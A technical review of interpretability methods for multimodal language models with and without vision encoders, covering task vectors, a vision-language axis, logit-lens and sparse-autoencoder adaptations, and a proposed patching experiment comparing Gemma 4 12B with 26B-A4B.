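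Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, compared three encoder-free models (SOLO, EVE and SAIL) with three encoder-based models on 10,000 image-text pairs. They averaged the visual tokens and text tokens of each pair separately, then measured the CKA similarity between the two sets of averages at every layer. In the encoder-based models, similarity started fairly high, fell clearly in the middle layers and then recovered. In the encoder-free models, it began to change earlier and generally recovered in the later layers.

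CKA ignores the gap between $m_{\text{image}}$ and $m_{\text{text}}$, so the score can be high even when the image and text vectors are far apart. The image and the text were also in the same input, where each could attend to the other. The score may rise because text tokens have copied information from the image, even if the model represents a cat differently when it only reads about one than when it only sees one. Running the image and the text separately would prevent this copying.

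Image and text vectors can also be close in some places and far apart in most. The few mixed regions that *Through the LENS* found in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL contain related images and text. One region in LLaVA contains image patches and text about rockets and space launches, and one in Qwen3-VL contains image patches and text about polar bears. No one seems to have looked for such regions in a model without a separate vision encoder. *Mind the Gap No More* argues that a single vocabulary removes the gap between modalities, but it tested only DNA sequences and text.

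### Can a vector from text do the job of one from images?

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) tested whether vectors from text and images are interchangeable. They gave a model five text examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals. At the separator before the next answer, the residual stream holds a summary of the task, which they call a task vector. They copied this vector into the same position of a second run, where the model saw only a flag. If the vector works for images as well as text, the model should name that country's capital.

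The study covers six tasks, including currencies, Latin names of animals and colours of food. Two of its models, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, have vision encoders. The third, Mantis-Fuyu, is a version of Fuyu further trained on instructions. The table shows average accuracy. A model that always gave the most common answer among its examples would score 0.14.

| How the model gets the task | Question | Mantis-Fuyu | LLaVA-1.5 | Idefics2 |
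|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text examples in the prompt | Image | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Task vector from text | Image | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Task vector from images | Image | 0.20 | – | 0.31 |
| Task vector from text | Text | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Task vector from images | Text | 0.25 | – | 0.42 |

The task vector from text raises Mantis-Fuyu's accuracy on images from 0.09 to 0.31. The 0.09 baseline is low because models that get text examples in the prompt often just describe the image. The same vector scores 0.34 on text questions, which is a more informative comparison because it shows that the vector works almost as well on images as on text. Transfer also works in the other direction, from example images to text questions. Vectors from images do worse on both kinds of question, perhaps because the model has to recognise each flag or animal before it can work out the task.

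Mantis-Fuyu has no vision encoder, so task vectors can be interchangeable without one. The best layer for the transfer was later in Mantis-Fuyu than in the other two models, where it was near the middle. Mantis-Fuyu may need more layers to recognise the image before it can apply the task, but one encoder-free model is not enough to establish this.

However, the task vector always comes from a text position, even when the examples are images. The experiment shows that the model can summarise a task in the same form whether the examples are text or images, but not that visual tokens and words represent a cat in the same way. In Idefics2, Luo and colleagues found that task vectors grouped by task, while the image and text vectors they summarised did not.

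Luo and colleagues also took task vectors from Vicuna and Mistral, the text-only models on which the encoder-based LLaVA and Idefics2 were built. Vicuna's vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with LLaVA's, and Mistral's had 0.89 with Idefics2's, compared with 0.58 for mismatched pairs. On images, the text-only models' vectors gave slightly higher accuracy than the multimodal models' own, with 0.37 versus 0.32 in LLaVA and 0.52 versus 0.51 in Idefics2. LLaVA and Idefics2 therefore seem to apply tasks to images in a form that the earlier models learned from text alone.

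*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) found a similar effect in two other encoder-based models. Vectors extracted from language models on text-only problems raised average accuracy on multimodal problems from 66.6% to 68.3% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 67.8% to 69.0% in InternVL2.5.

Luo and colleagues did not run the parent test on Mantis-Fuyu, so the LLaVA result cannot explain where Mantis-Fuyu's task vectors come from. EVE would be a good model for this test because it has no vision encoder and its parent model is Vicuna.

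### Replacing image patches with colour words

Wu and colleagues intervened on the visual tokens themselves. They showed Chameleon-7B images with two plain colours, for example red and blue, and asked which colours it saw. At every patch of one colour, from some layer $\ell$ onwards, they replaced the residual stream with a difference between two vectors from the output layer:

$$h_i^{k} = u_{\text{new colour}} - u_{\text{old colour}} \qquad \text{for all } k \geq \ell$$

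If $u_{\text{green}} - u_{\text{red}}$ replaces the red patches, the model should answer "green and blue". The blue half is a check, since a vector that simply pushed the model to say "green" could change that part of the answer too. With the best choice of $\ell$, Chameleon named both the new colour and the unchanged one in more than 80% of 48 cases.

The text part of Chameleon can therefore read a word's vector at an image position. But the replacement deletes whatever was there, so the original patches may still encode red in a completely different way. Chameleon might treat the new vectors as words placed inside an image. A better test would add the difference between the vectors for "green" and "red" to the patches instead of replacing them, since the model would have to combine that difference with its own visual representation. Another option is the reverse test, adding the difference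 between green and red patches to a sentence about a red object.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) tested emotion vectors derived from text on encoder-based models. In Qwen3-VL, steering the visual tokens with these vectors raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 6.07 and 4.77 on two sets of face photographs, close to the effect of vectors derived from images. Text-derived vectors also worked in InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3.

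The emotion vectors from text and from images had similar effects despite their low cosine similarity. This may be because later layers use only a small part of each vector, and the two vectors are similar in that part. So a low similarity between the image and text directions for a concept is poor evidence that they function differently. Researchers have not yet repeated this experiment on Chameleon or Gemma 4 12B.

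### Does the model use the direction that separates images from text?

The direction $v$ separates image vectors from text vectors. Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment on Chameleon and Emu3 is described above, call it the vision-language axis. They removed all or part of it while models answered text-only questions. One task was navigation, in which the model reads a list of steps and turns and must say whether they lead back to the starting point. The main control task was evaluating Boolean expressions.

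Removing the axis lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 points in Chameleon-7B but by only 2.0 points in LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of similar design. The researchers conclude that training on images introduced this use of the axis in Chameleon.

The comparison with LLaMA-7B is weak evidence for this conclusion. Chameleon was trained from scratch, not from LLaMA-7B, and directions in separately trained models do not line up. Chameleon's axis is therefore probably close to an arbitrary direction in LLaMA-7B, and removing it would do little even if LLaMA-7B had a similar navigation direction of its own. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about transfers between other unrelated models.

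The comparison is better in the Qwen family, where the multimodal model has a text-only parent. An axis from Qwen2.5-VL also impaired spatial tasks in that parent, Qwen2.5-7B, by 18.5 points more than the controls did. In that family, training on images seems to have strengthened an axis that the language model already used.

### Which layers use the axis?

The study covers ten models, with and without vision encoders. For five of them, the table shows the layers where removal had a strong selective effect, numbered from 0. The last column is the drop on a spatial task minus the drop on a control task. Qwen3-VL-8B was tested on different tasks, so its value in that column is not directly comparable with the others.

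| Model | Vision encoder | Layers | Total layers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | No | 5 | 32 | 33.2 |
| Chameleon-30B | No | 12–23 | 48 | 33.2 |
| Emu3 | No | 0–7 | 32 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Yes | 0–8 | 36 | 30.0 |
| BAGEL | Yes, for understanding images | 21–27 | 28 | 16.8 |

Whether a model has a separate vision encoder does not predict the depth at which the effect appears. It appears as early in Qwen3-VL-8B, which has an encoder, as in Chameleon-7B and Emu3, which do not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the depth depends on how each model connects vision and language, but the models also differ in size, training and how the researchers computed the axis.

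BAGEL uses one kind of visual token to understand images and another to generate them. Only the axis from the generation tokens had a selective effect on the spatial tasks. This might mean that generating images teaches a model to put spatial information into a simple form. Chameleon and Emu3 use the same codes for both purposes, so they can't be used for this comparison. The effect was less selective than the table suggests, since removing this axis from BAGEL lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 53.6 points.

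### Chameleon-30B and the choice of axis

For Chameleon-7B, the researchers took the axis from the embedding table. The same method had no effect in Chameleon-30B, whichever layers they chose. Removing the axis more strongly also had no effect until it damaged the model in general. An axis taken from activations on random image codes, rather than on a real image, failed too. The researchers at first concluded that the larger model had separated spatial reasoning from the difference between modalities.

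They later withdrew this conclusion. They passed 50 real photographs through Chameleon's own tokenizer, placed each photograph's 1,024 codes in a full sequence with text, and computed a new axis at each layer from the resulting activations. Removing this axis from layers 12 to 23 lowered navigation accuracy from 57.6% to 24.0%, but accuracy on Boolean expressions hardly changed (55.6% to 55.2%).

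The new axis was almost perpendicular to the one from the embedding table, with a cosine similarity of about 0.01. The embedding table contains the token vectors before the first layer. By layer 12, attention and the MLPs have updated those vectors many times, so the direction that separates images from text need not be the same as it was at the input.

Even in Chameleon-7B, the two methods give different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 at layer 5, and removing either direction impairs navigation. A model can therefore have several vision-language axes. The difference between the two tasks was also larger when the researchers built the new axis for Chameleon-7B from photographs (37.2 points) than when they built it from images of random pixels (14.8 points).

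In Emu3, an axis from random image codes suggested a second group of important layers near the end of the model (24 to 31). The selective effect in those layers disappeared when the axis came from photographs, but the effect in the early layers remained.

### Visual content or a modality marker?

Removing the axis might damage a model even if it removes no visual content. Text tokens normally have a certain value along the axis, and setting this value to zero makes their representations less typical of text. The model could then fail because it no longer processes its input as text.

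The selective damage is evidence against this explanation, since losing such a marker should also affect logic problems. The control with 20 equally large random directions is also evidence against it. In layers 0 to 7 of Chameleon-7B, the difference between the tasks averaged -1.9 points across the random directions, compared with 15.2 for the axis.

But a loss of spatial ability alone can't explain the drop in accuracy on the navigation questions. These have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would get about half of them right. Chameleon-7B was already below that at 42.0%, and it fell to 14.4%. Emu3 fell from 41.6% to 0%. The models must have stopped giving valid answers or become systematically wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changes in how Chameleon-7B answers explain part of its results on such tasks.

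They rely more on tests where the model still gives complete answers. In one, the model reads a description of a scene and has to work out how it looks from another position, choosing from four answers. Removing the axis lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3%, close to chance, although almost all its answers were still complete. Removing each of five random directions instead changed accuracy by at most 4 points. Chameleon-7B does no better than chance on this kind of task even without intervention, so the best evidence comes from a model with a vision encoder.

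Removing the axis greatly impaired memory for colours and materials in a described scene only in Qwen3-VL-32B, where accuracy fell from 100% to 29%. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44% in Chameleon-7B and fell from 100% to 96% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The axis seems to matter mostly for spatial properties in the smaller models and for a wider range of visual properties in the largest one.

Even in Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the axis affects more than spatial reasoning. In a control task that asks for an object's colour after a series of repaintings, removing it lowered accuracy by 20.7 points after three repaintings and by 52.0 points after twelve. Part of the axis's role may therefore be to help the model keep track of anything that changes over a long description.

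The axis also does not seem to store spatial information. A probe on Chameleon-7B's full activation at layer 5 predicted with 84% accuracy whether the route in a navigation problem ended ahead of or behind the start, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. The value along the axis alone predicted such facts poorly in most models. Zhang and colleagues describe the axis as a carrier, which the model needs in order to use spatial information stored elsewhere. The axis resembles a modality marker in that neither contains much information about what is in a scene.

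A small change to the intervention would help to separate the two. Instead of setting the value along the axis to zero, researchers could set it to the average for text tokens, $\bar{p}$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h^{\top}v - \bar{p})\,v$$

This keeps any constant signal that marks a token as text and removes only the differences between text tokens. If navigation accuracy still drops, those differences matter, but if it recovers, the original drop came from removing the constant signal.

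All these prompts were text, so the experiments do not show that a model uses the axis for images too. To test this, researchers could ask the same questions about photographs and about written descriptions of them, and remove the axis only at the text positions. One question might be whether a cup is to the left of a plate. If the model uses the axis for both images and text, removing it would lower accuracy on spatial questions in both cases and leave accuracy on colour questions mostly unchanged. Chameleon-7B would be a poor choice for this test, because Wu and colleagues found that it could not answer questions about the spatial relation of two colours even without an intervention. Gemma 4 12B is more capable, but it has no image codes in its vocabulary, so researchers would have to find its axis using real images in full sequences, the method that worked for Chameleon-30B.

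## How can a method built for adapter-based models be moved over and tested?

Most tools from adapter-based research will run on Chameleon or Gemma 4 12B after small changes to the code, but it is harder to know whether the results still mean the same thing. Patching and probes are the easiest to move over because they need only activations and answers. The logit lens also depends on what the model learned to predict at each position. Sparse autoencoders depend on where researchers attach them, and several existing ones are attached inside a vision encoder.

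### The logit lens and image codes

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the logit lens to images in the usual way, treating the top-ranked words at a visual token as a description of the patch. This works only if the output layer produces meaningful words at image positions, which depends partly on the training loss. According to Serra and colleagues, the loss covers image and text tokens in Chameleon, Emu3, Janus and VILA-U, but only text tokens in LLaVA-OneVision and Pixtral.

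At a patch showing a cat's ear, the lens can therefore return Chameleon's code for the next patch, which might contain more fur or part of the sofa. A code that matches the next patch shows that the model predicts its texture, which it can do without recognising a cat.

When a model is trained with a loss on text only, its image positions have no direct target. No layer reads a visual token's output from the last layer, so the text loss never shapes that output. At a text position, the lens at the last layer gives the model's actual prediction, which is a useful check on the method, but visual tokens in such a model offer no equivalent check. Gemma 4 12B is probably such a model, since it has no image codes to predict.

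The simplest repair for Chameleon and Emu3 is to drop the image codes before computing probabilities. With $s_u$ for the lens score of vocabulary entry $u$ and $T$ for the set of text entries, the restricted lens is

$$p_{\text{text}}(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_{u \in T} e^{s_u}}$$

Ranking only the words excludes the image codes, which make up an eighth of Chameleon's vocabulary and almost half of Emu3.5's. The words keep their relative order, so the restriction adds no information. If image codes held 99.9% of the probability, the top word leads only within the remaining 0.1%, and it may do so for every image. Researchers should report how much probability the image codes held. They should also compare the score of "cat" with its score at the same position in a matching image without a cat, which cancels any constant preference for the word.

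Ranks are often easier to compare across layers than probabilities. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) uses the rank of a word $w$ at a visual token, which for a joint vocabulary would count only text entries:

$$\mathrm{rank}(w) = 1 + \left|\{u \in T : s_u > s_w\}\right|$$

In one of the study's examples, the tokens on a plate give nothing useful in the early layers, but from the middle layers on they give "plate", "white" and "round". The image comes before the question, so the ranks depend on the image alone. Gemma's standard format puts the text first, so a lens study of Gemma would have to keep the text identical across images.

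The vocabulary can also be too small. Luo and colleagues compare just three preset tokens at each layer, one each for the input, the task and the answer. This shows clearly which of the three dominates, but one of them always ranks first, even when all three are very unlikely.

Wu and colleagues' work on Chameleon-7B seems to be the only published use of the lens on any of these four models (Chameleon, Emu3, Fuyu and EVE). At each patch, they added up the lens probabilities of all the nouns in the image's caption and compared the sum with the same sum for a caption that shared as few of those nouns as possible. For the object labels, they used only patches where one object filled more than half the pixels. They don't mention removing image codes. If the codes took most of the probability, the sums for words would be small and would vary with how confident Chameleon was about the next code.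 Their weak result for object labels might therefore improve with the restricted lens, and rerunning the test would take little work.

### When the output layer cannot read the image

Restricting the vocabulary does not help if the model stores image content in directions that the output layer ignores. Ogata and Nakashima provide a rough guide to where this is likely. At each layer, they found the 20 main directions of variation among image vectors and among text vectors, then scored how closely the two sets align from 0 to 1, where random directions score about 0.06.

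In Gemma 4 12B, the overlap rises from 0.06 at the input to 0.53 at layer 19 and then falls again. The lens may therefore work best in layers 18 to 22, whereas in LLaVA it keeps improving until late in the network. In Chameleon, the overlap never exceeds 0.091, even though a classifier can identify the object at layer 8. So an unreadable lens result in Chameleon would be very weak evidence that the object's identity is missing.

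One solution is to train a translation from each layer into words. The usual method, called the tuned lens, fits a linear map that makes an intermediate activation reproduce the model's own final prediction at the same position. In Chameleon, that prediction is the next image code, so the map would learn to predict image codes instead of words. It therefore needs a different target, such as the language model's final state, which Huang and Wang use for their averaged map. *LatentLens* avoids training altogether by searching through stored caption activations.

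Another option is to train a linear map from the visual tokens of an object to the output vector of its name. This is close to a probe, and Wu and colleagues warn that trained readers of this kind can overfit. To check for this, one could train the map on 80 kinds of object and test it on 20 others. A map that had only memorised the 80 names would fail on the other 20, so if it succeeds, the model must arrange images and words in related ways.

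### Where to put a sparse autoencoder

There seems to be no published sparse autoencoder for an encoder-free model. The 2026 studies all use models with a vision encoder, and each choice of where to place the autoencoder assumes the model has something that Fuyu or Gemma 4 12B may lack.

In adapter-based models, the vision encoder is the most convenient place to train a feature dictionary. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 32,768 features on a frozen CLIP encoder to avoid complications from the connector and from mixing with text. They weighted each feature by the attention from the text to the image patches where the feature is active, and switched features off to see whether the answer changed. When shown a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, LLaVA-NeXT described a duck. After the researchers removed the duck features and strengthened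 the rabbit features, it described a rabbit.

The intervention is better evidence than the attention weights. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of feeding images into a language model and found that the amount of attention alone did not explain which performed better. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary on the encoder misses how the language model transforms the image afterwards. In Gemma 4 12B, the same layers perform both that transformation and the recognition.

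Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use the border between the networks differently. They give the encoder of Gemma 3 or InternVL3 a blank white image, steer it by adding one feature at every position, and ask the language model what it sees. To score a description, they generate images from it and check how often these activate the feature more strongly than random images do. For Gemma 3, this happened 67.5% of the time with steering alone, up to 79.1% with descriptions based on the images that activate the feature most, and up to 83.8% with both combined.

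This trick could work in Gemma 4 12B if the feature is added to the visual tokens of a blank image at some early layer. It would need a control because the remaining layers both process images and generate text, so a feature close to a word's direction could make the model output that word without representing anything visual. Adding the feature to a text position instead would show how much of the effect comes from the word.

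Dictionaries can also be trained on activations inside the language model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained some on the visual tokens of Gemma 4 E2B, a small model with a vision encoder, at layer 26 of 35. The same relative depth in Gemma 4 12B would be about layer 36. Ogata and Nakashima's noise experiment suggests that the visual tokens no longer affect the answer by that layer, at least for their yes-or-no question. A dictionary trained there might therefore contain features that are easy to name but no longer affect the answer.

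Even the scoring can assume an encoder. Grandien and colleagues measure how coherent a feature is by comparing the images that activate it:

$$s(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \cos(e_i, e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j}$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's rescaled activation on image $i$, and $e_i$ is an encoder's vector for that image. For Gemma 4 12B, $e_i$ could come from a separate model such as DINOv2. A feature for something that DINOv2 represents poorly, perhaps a particular word on a sign, would then look incoherent even if it were consistent.

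The same study found that specific features often suppress general ones, a pattern called absorption. For example, a feature for "tennis racket" may be active while the one for "tennis" is not. Switching off a single feature can therefore leave the concept in place, so the model may still use the concept even if the measured effect is small.

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, looked for features that respond to both images and text. They examined 5,000 features at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT's language model and classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. They counted a feature as multimodal if descriptions of its top images and its top texts were similar enough, using a cut-off of 0.8. A cut-off of 0.7 raised the multimodal count to 223 and a cut-off of 0.9 lowered it to 23, so these counts should not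 serve as a benchmark for comparing models.

### Starting from the parent's dictionary

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) take existing dictionaries for a text-only parent model and train them further on activations from the multimodal model. Each feature keeps its index in the dictionary, so one can compare its direction before and after the further training. They focus on the features whose directions changed most and that also respond to images.

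Training on text positions alone gave the best reconstruction and stayed closest to the parent's dictionary. Including visual tokens rotated early-layer features much more, which the researchers attribute to the connector's output being unlike anything the language model had processed before. Removing single spatial-relation features at the text positions lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 10 to 15 points on average, depending on the model, but changed accuracy on general questions by at most 1.5 points. The spatial questions came from the examples that activate each feature most, so the drop on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

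This approach needs a parent language model, which rules out Gemma 4 12B, Inkling and Chameleon. EVE's parent is Vicuna, but someone would first need a dictionary for Vicuna. NEO-9B looks more promising because it was built from Qwen3-8B, and Batra and colleagues took one of their starting dictionaries from a collection for Qwen models. NEO-9B has six new layers before the original ones, so a dictionary for layer 10 of Qwen3-8B would belong at layer 16. The new layers would have no starting dictionary, and much of the early image processing probably happens there.

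| Study | Dictionary location | What it depends on | Closest option without an encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | CLIP encoder | Image features untouched by text | Visual tokens in early layers |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3 | A language model that can describe an edited encoder output | Steering early visual tokens, with a text control |
| Grandien and colleagues | Visual tokens in Gemma 4 E2B's language model | A layer where visual tokens still matter | Layers before about 23 in Gemma 4 12B |
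| Lanza and colleagues | Layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT's language model | Comparable image and text features in one layer | One dictionary for both modalities |
| Batra and colleagues | Language model, starting from its parent's dictionary | A text-only parent with a dictionary | EVE or NEO, but not Gemma 4 12B |

For Gemma 4 12B, the dictionary would have to start from random weights. Layers 10, 21 and 30 would cover the main stages. At layer 10, image and text have not yet mixed much; at layer 21, objects are easiest to identify; and by layer 30, the visual tokens should no longer matter. A captioned photograph has about 266 visual tokens and perhaps 20 words, so 93% of the training data would be visual unless the researchers balance it. They should also subtract the average image vector and the average text vector separately. Otherwise, some features may indicate little more than whether a token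 came from an image or text.

### Patching, knockout and steering

An experiment designed for LLaVA would intervene on the object's image patches and the words of the question. In an early-fusion model, it also has to intervene on the tokens around the image. In Chameleon, for example, patching the end-of-image token alone can change which animal the model names.

Attention is a poor guide to which tokens to include. Serra and colleagues found that the last visual token in Chameleon-7B receives 66 to 86% of the text's attention to the image in the middle and final layers, and that the 32nd visual token stands out in layers 5 to 10. Chameleon's grid is 32 codes wide, so the 32nd token ends the first row. In Emu3, a few tokens that describe the size of the image receive 10 to 40% in many layers. None of these positions holds much information about the animal. A careful experimenter would treat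 each of these groups separately, along with EVE's newline tokens and the special token at the start of its image.

The choice of layer matters just as much. Patching Chameleon's end-of-image token works in the middle layers but fails near the first and last layers, so a test at a single layer borrowed from LLaVA could miss the effect. Scanning every layer is safer. The strength of the intervention also has to fit the layer. Ogata and Nakashima used the same amount of noise throughout Gemma 4 12B, but in Chameleon they scaled it to the size of the activations, which changes considerably with depth. A steering vector of fixed length could therefore be far too strong at one layer of Chameleon and have almost no effect at another.

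Steering directions should come from real images in full sequences, because an axis taken from the embedding table was useless in Chameleon-30B. In Chameleon and Emu3, the tokenizer computes each code from more than one image patch, so changing an object between paired photographs may also change the codes next to it. Researchers should check which codes differ before deciding which positions to patch.

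Batra and colleagues remove a direction from the output of each attention block, each MLP and each whole layer, but only at text positions. In an adapter-based model, removing the direction at any position does not affect the encoder's image processing. In Gemma 4 12B, removing it at every position could damage recognition as well as the model's use of what it recognized. Removing it once at text positions and once at visual tokens would show whether recognition or the later use depends on the direction.

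In Inkling, information can still move between positions through the short convolutions after attention knockout. To block a route completely, one would also have to zero the blocked positions' contributions to those convolutions.

### Probes need an intervention

Sound in Gemma 4 12B shows how a probe alone can mislead about when a model stops using its input. Ogata and Nakashima's probe identified what a recording contained with 87.7% accuracy at layer 6 but only 36.1% at the final layer. Adding noise to the audio tokens still had a weak effect until about layers 22 to 24. The model may make little use of these tokens, but it keeps using them after the probe's accuracy peaks.

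A probe and an intervention can also share a direction. The classifier for objects has one weight vector per object, and it reads the average of the visual tokens. To make it favour "dog" over "cat", add the difference to every visual token:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha\,(w_{\text{dog}} - w_{\text{cat}})$$

One raises $\alpha$ until the probe's output switches to "dog" and checks whether the model's answer switches too. A random direction of the same length is the control. If copying all the activations from a dog photograph changes the answer but the probe's direction does not, the activations encode the object's identity in a form that the model uses, but the probe has found a different trace of it.

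### A proposed test on Gemma 4 12B

No one seems to have run the design proposed below. In the closest precedent, Ogata and Nakashima combined probes with noise in Gemma 4 12B and left activation patching for future work.

The test would use about 400 pairs of photographs that differ in one object, such as a cat and a dog of similar size on the same sofa. Researchers could make the second photograph with an image editor, then paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the object. Each visual token in Gemma 4 12B comes from the pixels of its own patch, so the inputs to the two runs differ only at the object's patches. In a model with a vision encoder, the encoder spreads the difference to other tokens before the language model starts.

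For each pair, the question is "What animal is on the sofa?" Gemma's standard format puts the question before the image, so the question's words cannot attend to the image and cannot pass its information on to the answer, which is the main route found in LLaVA. Information can reach the answer only directly from the image or through the few tokens after it (the end-of-image token and the markers that open the model's reply). A second version would put the image first, if Gemma still answers well in that order.

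The experiment has three steps.

1. Train a probe at every layer to name the object from the average of its patches, using other photographs, and test it on the pairs.
2. At every layer, copy the object's patches from the dog run into the cat run and measure the answer. Repeat this with all the visual tokens, and with an equal number of patches from elsewhere in the image.
3. Do the same with the end-of-image token alone, and then with the remaining tokens after the image.

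Let $m$ be the model's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat" at the answer position. The effect of a patch is

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{cat}}}{m_{\text{dog}} - m_{\text{cat}}}$$

A value of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the patched run behaves like the dog run. Copying the object's patches at the input must give exactly 1, because it turns one image into the other. Copying the begin-of-image token should give 0 at every layer, because that token comes before the image. These two cases test the code before anyone interprets a result.

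If $R$ falls across the layers for the object's patches but stays at 1 for all the visual tokens together, the information has spread to other patches. If it falls for all the visual tokens too, the information has moved to the text side. If $R$ rises for the end-of-image token at the same time, that would point to a narrow gate. Copying in the opposite direction, from the cat run into the dog run, would check that the result does not depend on which animal comes first. With five groups of positions, 48 layers and both directions, the scan takes about 192,000 short runs. A first pass could use only every fourth layer.

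The next step is to repeat everything on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has a vision encoder. If the encoder has $E$ layers, language model layer $\ell$ becomes layer $E + \ell$ on a common axis, and the scan runs from the encoder's first layer to the language model's last. The encoder appears to use patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so each 48-pixel visual token would correspond to nine positions in the encoder. An encoder layer does much less computation than a language model layer, so the researchers should also plot the curves against the share of total computation and not rely on a conclusion that holds on only one of the two axes.

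### What would count as transfer?

A method transfers if its readings predict the effects of interventions about as well in Gemma 4 12B as in the 26B model, even if the readings themselves differ. Researchers should set the criteria before looking at the results. The following criteria are one example.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| In both models, the probe names the object before $R$ falls for all the visual tokens together | The probe can locate recognition in both |
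| Once the probe can name the object, its patches have a much higher $R$ than equally many others, in both models | Studying an object at its own patches transfers |
| The probe succeeds in the 12B model, but moving activations along its direction changes the answer only in the 26B model | The probe does not transfer as evidence of use |
| The end-of-image token takes over in the 12B model only | Patching transfers, and the models use different routes |
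| The object's patches stop mattering early in the 12B model, but all the visual tokens together still matter | Methods that rely on an object's location need a different set of patches |

The second row applies only at layers where the object is already readable. At the input of the 12B model, the object's patches automatically rank first, so the result at that layer is not evidence for the method.

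The same pairs can test the logit lens. For each photograph, one subtracts the lens score of "cat" from that of "dog" at the object's patches, then checks whether the change in this value between the two photographs predicts $R$ across pairs. If it predicts $R$ in the 26B model but not in the 12B model, the lens needs one of the translations described above. A sparse autoencoder trained at layer 21 could be tested the same way, with only its "cat" and "dog" features copied across.

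### What stays uncontrolled

Any difference between the two Gemma models could have causes other than the encoder. Suharitdamrong and colleagues name four that commonly confound such comparisons: training data, number of visual tokens, model size and optimisation. Only the number of visual tokens is easy to match here, by giving both models the same token budget.

The 26B model uses a mixture of experts and activates about 4 billion parameters per token, as its name indicates, while the 12B model uses all of its parameters. Patching an activation in the 26B model can send a token to different experts, which may itself affect the results. The models also differ in text ability, and keeping only pairs that both models answer correctly would favour easy images. According to Harwath and colleagues, the encoders of the other Gemma 4 models were pretrained separately, so the 26B model has also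 benefited from images that the 12B model may never have processed.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using the same encoder, training data and recipe with three ways of passing the image to the language model. Placing visual tokens in the input sequence did best overall, with the clearest lead on reading text and on video. Removing the training data that involved reading lowered nearly every score for that design, while the other two designs improved on several tests. The effect of a dataset can therefore depend on the architecture, so matching the data would not make two models equivalent in every respect.

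The small models that Ge and colleagues trained with and without SigLIP 2 come closer to a controlled pair, but the one without an encoder hardly uses scanned documents, though it does use charts. The design is therefore worth running on both pairs, with animals and other objects for the Gemma models and charts that differ in a single bar for the small ones. If the same difference appeared in both pairs, the missing encoder would be a much more likely cause.
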